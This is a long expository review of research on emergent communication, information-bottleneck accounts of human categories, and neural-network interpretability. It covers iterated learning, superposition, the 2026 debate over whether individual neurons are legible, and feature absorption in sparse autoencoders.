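Kirby and colleagues developed iterated learning, a framework for studying how languages evolve. Each generation learns the language from examples produced by the one before, uses it to communicate, and produces examples for the next. Because no learner sees the whole language, anything learners cannot work out from the examples tends to disappear.

Suppose there are 64 objects, one for each combination of eight colours and eight shapes, and messages consist of two symbols from a vocabulary of eight. There are exactly 64 possible messages, so an arbitrary lookup table can give each object its own message just as well as an orderly code can. Fewer than one in 10⁷⁹ of the possible one-to-one codes use one symbol for colour and the other for shape. Yet a learner that expects this arrangement can work out the whole code from nine well-chosen examples, whereas after nine examples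 of a lookup table it would still have to guess the other 55 messages.

Limiting the learner's data puts lookup tables at a disadvantage, however wide the channel is, because it restricts how much arbitrary detail a code can pass intact to the next generation. Limiting message size only restricts how many objects a code can distinguish. By itself, a limit on data would favour a language with one word for everything, which is the easiest to learn. *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes Kirby and colleagues' account, in which structure comes from combining the pressure to be easy to learn with the need to tell things apart.

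Memory limits can produce some structure even when nobody is communicating. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* (2017), people learned a set of sequences and tried to recall them. Each person's recollections became the next person's training material, and the sequences developed statistical properties like those of language.

Whether neural networks would do the same was uncertain, because people may favour structure for reasons that networks don't share. Machine-learning researchers, including Li and Bowling in 2019, have typically created a new generation by resetting the networks' weights. Ren and colleagues used a referential game with 64 objects that had two attributes of eight values each. Every generation went through four steps:

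1. The researchers reset the speaker and the listener.
2. The new speaker trained briefly on messages from the previous speaker, and the new listener then learned from the new speaker.
3. The two played the game together, which weeded out ambiguous messages.
4. The speaker produced messages for the objects, and these became the next generation's training data.

This experiment mainly limited the amount of training, as a substitute for showing each network only part of the language. The limit made the codes more orderly because networks learned orderly codes faster. A speaker trained on a disorderly code at first produced messages that were more orderly than its examples, and matched them only after further training. Stopping early preserved some of this extra order, which accumulated over the generations. The table shows averages for generations 71 to 80.

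| Speaker's training rounds per generation | Success in the game | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 800 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 8,000 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

With too little training, the speaker learned almost nothing from its predecessor. With too much, it copied the disorder as well.

The orderly codes also worked better on new objects. When the researchers left eight objects out of training and reset both agents each generation, the agents succeeded on 85% of those objects. They succeeded on 60% when only the speaker was reset, 9% when only the listener was reset and 14% with no resets. With half the objects left out, they succeeded on 56% with both resets and 10% with none. Resetting only the listener raised topographic similarity but did not help with new objects.

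Across many settings, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between topographic similarity and success on new objects. Chaabouni and colleagues had rarely found such a link. The results may differ partly because Ren and colleagues included settings with very little training, in which agents had hardly learned a code and so did badly on both measures.

The form of the input can prevent structure from developing. *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019) applied iterated learning to messages about how many objects of two kinds were present. Structured languages gradually became dominant when the agents received the two numbers side by side or saw a picture, but not when they received the input in a third format, called a "bag".

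These studies tested how well networks, not people, learned the codes. Still, a language that new learners can pick up from a few examples meets one condition for legibility.

### Colour names as compression

Human vocabularies offer a way to check how much detail a legible code should carry. Zaslavsky and colleagues (2018) applied the information bottleneck to colour words, in work that Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*. A speaker has a meaning m in mind and chooses a word w, from which a listener reconstructs a meaning m̂. The best vocabulary minimises

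I(m;w) + β E[D(m ‖ m̂)].

The first term is the vocabulary's complexity, the number of bits that words carry about meanings. The second measures how far the listener's reconstruction is from what the speaker meant.

Human languages come close to the best possible trade-off, though at different levels of complexity. Later studies found the same for pronouns, containers and other domains. Researchers can therefore describe languages with few or many colour words as efficient solutions for different values of β.

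The objective uses a model of colour perception to account for how similar colours are. Exact labels lack information about similarity, which is why pairing Labradors with martini glasses was as good as pairing them with poodles. The model represents each meaning as a probability distribution over similar colours, so the meanings of neighbouring shades overlap. Grouping scarlet with crimson therefore loses less information than grouping scarlet with green.

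### Agents that pay for complexity

Tucker and colleagues trained agents on a similar trade-off, with an added reward for success at a task. The agents maximise

λ_U E[U] − λ_I E[D(m ‖ m̂)] − λ_C I(m;w),

where U is the task reward and the three weights λ set the importance of usefulness, informativeness and simplicity.

Usefulness and informativeness can conflict. Suppose a passenger has only two words for telling an inattentive driver which way the car is pointing. If the driver only needs to stay on the road, the best words mean "straight" and "veering". If the driver needs to reconstruct the angle as accurately as possible, the words should each cover half the circle of possible directions. The second vocabulary may be worse for staying on the road but could help with other tasks, such as turning left or right.

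The agents choose words from a learned codebook, and a penalty on complexity makes them use fewer entries, so designers don't have to fix the number of words in advance. In a colour game, the speaker described a colour and the listener had to tell it from another. As the researchers raised the penalty's weight, λ_C, the agents' vocabularies shrank to as few as five words, and their complexity passed through the range found in 110 human languages.

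| Naming system | Distance from human languages | Shortfall from the best trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Agents trained on all three terms | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Agents with ordinary discrete symbols, trained for success | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Agents with a codebook, trained for success | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Theoretical optimum | 0.18 | 0 |

Lower is better in both columns. Agents trained only to succeed needed a preset vocabulary size and ended up with less human-like systems. The better agents had both a pressure for informativeness and a penalty on complexity, so the table does not show how much each contributed.

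Another experiment measured generalisation and resemblance to human language separately. Agents talked about photographs from a dataset of 25,000 images, each named in English by about 36 people. The researchers varied the weight on informativeness and tested the agents on kinds of object absent from training. More informative codes consistently worked better on these objects. To measure resemblance to English, the researchers compared distances between the agents' messages with distances between GloVe embeddings, which represent English words as lists of numbers. The match was best when the messages were about as informative as English names, and worsened when they became more detailed.

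The code that handled new objects best was more detailed than the one most like English. Resemblance to word embeddings is only indirect evidence of legibility, because the researchers did not ask anyone to interpret the messages.

### Whether people can choose the level of detail

*Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*, by Peng, Tucker and colleagues, did involve people. They trained image classifiers with a related codebook method and saved copies as the codes became simpler. A decoder can turn each codebook entry into a picture, called a prototype, that shows people what the entry represents. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, a detailed model had several prototypes for some classes, such as two kinds of handbag. In a simpler model, T-shirts, pullovers, coats, shirts and dresses shared one prototype.

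The best level of detail depended on the next task and on how much data was available for it. The researchers first taught the models to sort clothes into tops, shoes and other items, using one labelled example per class. Accuracy rose to about 70% as the codes became simpler, then fell once the codes merged items the task had to separate. With 50 examples per class, the models with the most detailed codes did nearly as well as any. When the models sorted another set of pictures into 20 categories, simplifying the codes only made results worse.

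Peng and colleagues tested whether people could pick the right model by recruiting 80 native English speakers through Prolific, in four groups of 20. Each group saw one of two kinds of model, presented either as prototypes or as a graph of reconstruction error during training. Participants chose the best of four saved copies of the model for each of three ways of grouping the ten classes. The table gives the share of correct choices.

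| Model and presentation | Tops, shoes and other | All ten classes | Three arbitrary groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, prototypes | 55% | 75% | 90% |
| New model, error graph | 10% | 70% | 85% |
| Earlier model, prototypes | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Earlier model, error graph | 10% | 80% | 85% |

Only the first grouping tested whether people could recognise when detail was unnecessary, because the most detailed copy was correct for the last two. On that first grouping, 11 of 20 people who saw the new model's prototypes chose correctly, compared with two of 20 in each of the other groups of participants and a chance rate of 25%. The earlier model also had a codebook and a penalty on information, but its prototypes did not help, so penalising complexity was not enough to make the level of abstraction visible to people.

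The instructions also made the task easier. Participants learned to look for a model that could represent the requested categories with the fewest prototypes and practised on two worked examples. The study shows that some people could apply this rule to pictures of clothes. It did not test whether they would have found the rule themselves or whether they could predict how a model would classify a new picture.

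### Where human categories look inefficient

If human vocabularies are close to optimal compression, we might expect a model that compresses well to develop human-like concepts. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, using psychologists' data from the 1970s on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. They took the representations of these items from more than 40 language models and grouped them with k-means, which looks for compact clusters.

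The clusters broadly matched the human categories. Agreement averaged about 0.55 at each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. BERT, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, which matched or exceeded the scores of models a hundred times larger. But the models represented differences within a category poorly. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, yet for most models the similarity between an item and its category name correlated with human typicality ratings at less than 0.2. The layers that best separated the categories were worse at preserving typicality.

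Shani and colleagues then scored both sets of categories by

I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its category),

where X is the item and C its category. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. The researchers conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep extra detail that makes their concepts flexible.

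The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the loss of typicality. The comparison favours the models' clusters, because K-means chooses clusters to make the distances in the second term small, while the human categories came from psychologists who had never seen the models' representations. The result is also consistent with the work on colour, which measured how well a listener could recover a speaker's meaning. Human categories can be efficient by that measure even if their items do not cluster compactly inside a language model. The score had no clear relation to how well models did on a broad test of knowledge (r = −0.20).

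The typicality result still matters for legibility. A person who finds a cluster for "bird" could reasonably assume that robins are near its centre and penguins near its edge, but that assumption would be unreliable for most of these models.

### Limited memory while listening

A code can be compositional even if people would not recognise its parts. Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, imagine a language in which one word means a cat's head and a dog's head, and another means their bodies. Its sentences have reusable parts from which a learner could generalise. The need to learn from a few examples therefore does not by itself explain why real languages have separate words for a cat and a dog, or why the sounds of each word stay together.

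Futrell and Hahn attribute both to a limit on how much of a message people have to keep in mind to predict the rest. They measure this with predictive information,

E = I(past; future) = Σₙ (hₙ − h),

where hₙ is the uncertainty about a symbol given the n − 1 symbols before it, and h is the uncertainty that remains given the entire past. E is low when a few recent symbols are almost as useful for prediction as the full history.

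Suppose a message reports two independent coin flips, and each coin lands heads two times in three. If each letter reports one coin, the first letter does not help predict the second. If the second letter reports whether the coins match, the two letters share about 0.07 bits, which a listener has to remember to predict as well as possible. Futrell and Hahn compared all the ways to encode three unevenly weighted coins in three two-valued letters. Only the codes with one letter per coin had the lowest predictive information.

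With fair coins, every one-to-one code would tie, because all the messages would be equally common. Kuciński and colleagues proved that data cannot identify the right properties in this case. Uneven frequencies and correlations both break the tie. When two of the coins tended to land the same way, the best code eventually combined them in one unit. Real words follow this pattern. The properties of a cat, such as having fur and being a mammal, usually occur together, and no part of the word "cat" stands for any one of them. The number of cats is largely independent of those properties, and English marks it separately with "-s".

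Real languages also had lower predictive information than altered versions of themselves. In all 61 languages tested, the sound sequences of words scored lower than versions with the sounds scrambled within each word. In 12 languages, pairs of adjectives and nouns scored lower than most versions with shuffled letters or meanings. Orders of determiner, number, adjective and noun with lower predictive information tended to be more common across languages (r = −0.69).

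These comparisons show that languages have the property, but not how they acquired it. Futrell and Hahn suggest that it could come from efficient habits in conversation or from learners' memory limits. Their simulations compared ready-made codes instead of training agents to invent them, so the simulations do not test whether a penalty on predictive information would lead neural agents to divide the world as people do.

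## Giving a network fewer dimensions

Every layer of a neural network has a fixed number of dimensions, which designers usually choose based on computing cost. If a tighter channel favours general properties, narrower layers should represent broader categories. But the most influential account of narrow layers predicts that they store unrelated features in the same units, which makes each unit harder to interpret. In late 2026, researchers reopened the question of whether real networks do this.

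### The residual stream

In a transformer, the main shared channel is the residual stream, a list of numbers that the network keeps for each token. Every layer reads the list, computes an update and adds it to the numbers already there. Attention layers fetch information from the lists of other tokens, while feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, work on one token's list at a time. Earlier layers can influence later ones only through these lists.

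The hidden units of an MLP are its neurons. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, each neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed vector to the stream. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has a stream of 4,096 dimensions per token and 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. There are 112 neurons for every dimension of the stream, so they cannot each have their own.

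The stream has too few directions that do not interfere with each other. Later layers read it mostly through weighted sums, and a sum that picks out one feature also picks up part of any other feature whose direction overlaps with it. The number of bits is not the limit, since at 16 bits per number the stream could hold 65,536 bits for each token.

The stream's individual dimensions also need not be meaningful, because later layers can undo a rotation of the stream, just as a linear decoder can undo a rotation of a variational bottleneck's codes. But the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' values would change the result. Researchers looking for readable units have therefore concentrated on neurons and on directions in the stream.

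### Why rare features overlap

Elhage, Olah and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied what a small network does when it has more features than dimensions. Each input lists n feature values, and each value is zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list x into a shorter list h = Wx, then tries to rebuild it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Training minimises

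Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each column of W is the direction that the network gives to one feature.

In the smallest case, two features share one dimension, and each is active 5% of the time, independently of the other. The network can store the difference, h = x₁ − x₂. When only x₁ is active, h is positive, so the first output equals x₁ and ReLU sets the second to zero. When only x₂ is active, the reverse happens. The outputs are wrong only when both features are active, which happens on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs. A network that used the dimension only for x₁ would lose x₂ on 5% of inputs.

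The advantage depends on the features being rare and unrelated. The table gives the average loss for three ways to use the single number, with both features equally important and b set to zero.

| What the number stores | Independent features | Features always active together |
|---|---|---|
| The first feature only | 0.0167 | 0.0167 |
| The difference between the two | 0.0008 | 0.0167 |
| The average of the two | 0.0160 | 0.0042 |

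Overlapping two independent features with opposite signs is 20 times better than dropping one. If the two features always occur together, they interfere with each other every time they appear, so merging them into a single, more general feature is better. If independent features were active on every input, overlapping them would be worse than dropping one and always guessing its average value.

Researchers call this overlapping arrangement superposition, a name that Olah and others used in 2020 for a pattern in an image model. Elhage and colleagues' network had two dimensions for five features of decreasing importance. When every feature was always active, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the others. When features were inactive 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming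 a pentagon. If one of those directions lies along the first dimension, the five features contribute 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 to that dimension. A positive value could then come from any of three features, so a person who inspected the dimension would find it polysemantic.

They also measured the share of a dimension that each feature receives,

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Wᵢ is the feature's direction and Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length one. The share is 1 for a feature with its own dimension, 1/2 for one of an opposite pair and 2/5 for one in a pentagon. In larger toy networks, the shares clustered around a few such fractions, and features switched abruptly between being dropped, overlapped and given their own dimension. When the researchers applied ReLU to the hidden numbers as well, which made them behave like neurons, common features tended to get one neuron each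 and rare ones shared.

How a network represents features depends on more than its width. In a toy network with 1,000 features, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that frequent features were better represented. It also found that changing weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights towards zero, changed the degree of superposition even when the number of dimensions stayed the same.

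If real networks behave like the main toy model, a narrow layer is harder to read and no more abstract, because each feature keeps its own direction and picks up noise from the others. But most of these experiments used independent features, which a network gains nothing by merging. When features were correlated and the network had few dimensions, it sometimes merged them, keeping what they had in common and discarding the difference. The kinds of car in a set of photographs are not independent in the way that cars and cats may be, so we can't tell from the toy model whether a real network would merge them or keep them separate.

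### Cammarata's case for legible neurons

The main evidence for superposition in real networks came from neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things. The most famous, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded from work on a one-layer language model that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Many researchers turned instead to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary.

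Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped publish the early examples but now thinks he and his colleagues misread them. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he calls a working hypothesis, argues that when a network has limited room, each neuron comes to represent something broader rather than several unrelated things.

The image experiments began with the last layer of InceptionV1, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly legible. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars.

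*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an account by the Chinese trade publication Leiphone, reports a similar result with a tighter bottleneck. Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. No information could bypass that layer. All ten neurons were still interpretable but responded to broader categories, and one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten narrower curve detectors. This is evidence against superposition only if the retrained network still recognised most of what the original did, because a layer that dropped whatever it could not group would also look interpretable.

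Cammarata also reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron. Leiphone describes it as a detector of V shapes that also responds to foxes' faces and flames, and whose activation becomes negative for round shapes. The earlier tool synthesised images to activate the neuron as strongly as possible, and these contained whiskers and fur because the training data included so many animals. The new method synthesises images that activate the neuron more as real photographs do.

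Older evidence from the same model supports the other side. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons. At least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable helped represent interpretable features. Leiphone reports that Cammarata found features from sparse autoencoders to be several times broader than the original neurons, so the two findings conflict on which units are finer.

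For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron in this model can activate positively or negatively, and Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. An automated project that he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of an earlier model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

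Cammarata warns against treating any single cleanliness score as precise. The 90% depends on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one thing. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", a connection missed because the tool processed only the preceding text. In sets that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered strong activations, but the samples were small.

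Counting poles separately also does not rule out the simplest kind of superposition. In the two-feature example, positive values of the shared number mean one feature and negative values mean the other, except in the rare collisions. An audit would find two clean poles even if the features were unrelated.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops new jobs from the ones it already has. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense to someone who watches the neuron develop during training. But someone who had seen only the first two jobs might not have predicted the third, and with enough intermediate steps almost any two things can seem related.

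Other researchers were divided. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's article *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. He also objected that the essay stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Cammarata agreed that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

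### Testing what neurons do

The essay's technical companion replaced some of these judgements with predictions. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

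AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Two other tests were harder than this comparison with random text. In the first, the researchers removed a neuron's strong activations and substituted values simulated from its description. The substitutes undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. In the second, the descriptions helped agents write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

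These results are good evidence that the descriptions capture when a neuron is strongly active, although the readers were models, not people. They are weaker evidence about superposition, because a description can list two unrelated functions and still predict well. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and claim only that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions.

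inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the removal test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each had to keep on every token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The same pattern appeared in all four families of ordinary, single-MLP models. Someone tracing one prediction in a small model would therefore have far fewer neurons to follow, even though each takes part in a larger share of predictions. Broader neurons would explain that larger share, but so would neurons with several unrelated jobs.

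In the reply, inneratom-ai also questions how selective the neurons in mixture-of-experts models are. In two such models, neurons looked selective on the tokens that the router sent them, but they looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method sorted the tokens instead. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

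In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output, whereas earlier work had looked mostly at which inputs activate it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs alone, and an automated description of those inputs had not mentioned the name.

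By this measure, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were more spread out, so they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

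The 1% figure covers only unrelated concepts added at once, so it excludes a neuron that adds one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative. Still, if neurons routinely mixed unrelated features of the same sign, their fixed output vectors should mix them too, and Shone and Dunlap rarely found this.

They also tested whether the readings were useful. Neurons chosen for their apparent meaning detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained steering methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neuron-based descriptions of a model's computation can be as sparse as those based on sparse autoencoders.

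The choice of text matters for all these tests, because a neuron that is easy to predict on ordinary web text may be harder to predict on the unusual inputs where oversight matters most. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that interpretability research began as an attempt to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations.

### Telling the two accounts apart

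Superposition and broadening both predict that neurons in a narrow layer will respond to more things. They differ in which things they predict will share a neuron, and several observations could distinguish the two explanations.

| Observation | If unrelated features overlap | If neurons broaden |
|---|---|---|
| The same network retrained from another random seed | Different jobs share a neuron each time | Similar groupings return |
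| How often one neuron's jobs occur in the same input | Rarely, because that limits collisions | Often or rarely, depending on what connects them |
| Fine distinctions in a narrower layer | They survive with more noise | Many disappear |
| A person guesses a hidden job from a neuron's other jobs | Little better than chance | Clearly better than chance |

The third observation would need careful interpretation, because several broad neurons can together identify something narrow, as "red" and "round" do. The fourth would need a control group, in which raters could judge invented neurons whose jobs came from random lists. This would show how often people find a connection where none exists. It would also make the results of inneratom-ai's planned labelling study of the 90% figure much easier to interpret.

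Both accounts could also be right about different parts of a transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects directions to overlap in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models that are close to full capacity. Linsefors argues that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that overlap everywhere would create too much noise.

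The geometry of the stream makes this plausible. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. If k features of equal strength are active at once, the others typically interfere with each one by about √(k/4,096) of its strength. That is 7% for 20 active features but 49% for 1,000, so the stream can hold far more features than it has dimensions as long as few are active together. On this view, people cannot read the narrow channel one dimension at a time, and the readable units are in the MLP layers, which are 3.5 times as wide in Llama-3.1-8B.

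The two accounts have different implications for abstraction. If features overlap, a narrower network still represents sports cars and vans separately, but less accurately. It becomes more abstract only when it runs out of room and drops the least important features. If neurons broaden, a narrower network does form more general categories, and Cammarata's image models are the clearest example so far. His evidence covers what the neurons respond to, but not whether the broader categories transfer better to new tasks.

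Neither account predicts that narrowing a layer will make its individual units easier to read, and superposition makes them harder to read. In Cammarata's experiments, units were legible at every size. A better architecture of the same size raised the share of interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost none to nearly all.

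## Allowing only a few features to be active at once

If a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, its activations might be easier to read as a longer list with a separate entry for each feature. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) turn the activations into such a list. It can be many times longer than the original activation vector, but only a few of its entries can be active at once.

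Researchers normally train an SAE on the activations of a trained network and leave that network unchanged. Experiments with SAEs therefore test whether a sparse description of a representation is legible and how general its features are, but not whether a network with a sparse channel would learn more abstract representations.

### From activations to labelled features

An SAE handles the activations for one token at a time:

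1. The encoder computes a score for every entry in its dictionary. Each score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant.
2. A sparsity rule sets most of the scores to zero.
3. The decoder has a fixed direction for each entry. It multiplies each remaining score by its direction and adds up the results to rebuild the activations.
4. During training, the error in the rebuilt activations determines how to adjust the encoder and the decoder.

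In the original version, the sparsity rule is a penalty, and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ,

where x is the original activations, x̂ is the rebuilt version, zⱼ is the score of entry j (never below zero) and λ is the price of activity. The decoder's directions usually have to have length one. Otherwise, the SAE could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the scores smaller. A TopK SAE has no penalty and simply keeps the k highest scores. BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens get more active entries than others.

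In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary of typical size, with 73,728 entries for the 2,304 activations per token in Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B. The limit is on how many entries can be active at once, not on how many the dictionary contains. If 40 entries are active in a dictionary of 65,536, identifying them takes about 481 bits, and recording the strength of each with 16 bits brings the total to about 1,100. The original activations could hold 36,864 bits at the same precision, so the code has about 3% of their capacity, even though the dictionary has 28 times as many entries as there are activations.

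The entries start without names, so a person or a language model labels each one based on passages where it is most active.

Neuroscientists used the same idea in the 1990s to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. In 2023, Anthropic and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* applied it to small language models. This work found entries for DNA sequences and legal terminology. By 2024, researchers had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Changing the entries could also change what a model wrote.

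But larger dictionaries tend to have several specific entries where a smaller one has a single general entry, which researchers call feature splitting. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) recounts a case in which a small dictionary had one entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger one had separate entries for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. Splitting is a problem because the larger dictionary often lacks the general entry.

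### Why the "animal" entry goes inactive on dogs

Suppose a quarter of all tokens concern animals, and a fifth of those concern dogs. The network represents "animal" by a direction a and "dog" by a perpendicular direction d, each with strength 1. The activations are a + d for a dog and a for any other animal. The table compares two dictionaries that both reconstruct these activations perfectly.

| | Separate entries | Absorbed |
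|---|---|---|
| Direction of the "animal" entry | a | a |
| Direction of the "dog" entry | d | a + d |
| Entries active on a dog | "animal" and "dog" | "dog" only |
| Entries active on a cat | "animal" | "animal" |
| Average number active per token | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The second dictionary has a lower total score because its "dog" entry already includes the animal direction. If every direction must have length one, the "dog" entry needs a score of √2 instead of 1, but that is still less than the total of 2 for separate entries.

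The "animal" entry goes inactive on dogs because its encoder changes. If the encoder measures a − d instead of a, its score is 1 for a cat and (a − d)·(a + d) = 0 for a dog. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect absorption and proved that training can reach it gradually. If the encoder measures a − δd and the "dog" entry has direction d + δa, reconstruction stays perfect for any δ between 0 and 1. The average penalty, before multiplying by λ, is

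p(dog) × (2 − δ) + p(other animal).

Every increase in δ lowers the penalty, so the pressure continues until absorption is complete.

The information is still there, since the "dog" entry adds the animal direction back, but the first entry is easy to mislabel. Someone who saw it activate on cats, horses and sparrows would call it "animal" and expect it to activate on dogs. In effect it means "animal, but not a dog", and its strongest examples don't show the exception.

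Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in how language models represent the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. One entry in a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B seemed to detect words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short", where a separate entry for that word was active instead. The "short" entry's direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the main entry's did, but the entry was about five times as strongly active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching off the "short" entry greatly reduced the model's tendency to give S as the first letter. Switching it off had no significant effect once the researchers had removed its "starts with S" component.

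To measure how often this happens, they trained a linear probe to recognise each first letter from the original activations. They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the SAE's main entries for their first letter. A word counted as absorption if one other entry pointed partly in the letter's direction and clearly mattered most for the model's answer. The absorption rate is the number of these words divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

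Every SAE they tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), a standard BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 entries and 40 active had an absorption rate of 0.49, so the entries that seemed to represent a word's first letter did not activate for about half the words.

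First letters are an unusual test because almost every common word could get its own entry, and the rate for categories such as "animal" could be quite different. However, the measure misses milder cases. In one of Chanin and colleagues' simulations, where the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general entry stayed active when both were present, but at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1.

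### Which entries can coexist

Dorrell explains absorption by working out which pairs of entries can remain in a fully optimised dictionary. For each pair, Dorrell takes the first entry's scores on all the inputs where the second is inactive, subtracts the first entry's overall average, and rescales the results so that the first entry's lowest possible score becomes −1. If θ is the angle between the two entries' directions, −cos θ must lie within the range of these rescaled scores. Otherwise, a small change to the dictionary would lower the loss.

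Two independent on-off features that are each active no more than half the time pass this test at any angle. "Labrador" and "dog" fail it because "Labrador" is never active without "dog", which shrinks the range to the single point −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which would make the two directions identical. A fully optimised dictionary therefore cannot contain intact entries for both "dog" and "Labrador". It can instead contain an entry for each breed in place of "dog", which is splitting, or a "dog" entry that covers only the breeds without their own entries, which is absorption.

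Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of entries in an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early model from OpenAI. The condition held for every pair on the kind of English web text used in training, but some pairs violated it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, an entry for French loan words was active so widely on French text that it was active wherever another entry, for a point of grammar, was active. A label that fits an entry on English text may therefore not fit it on other text.

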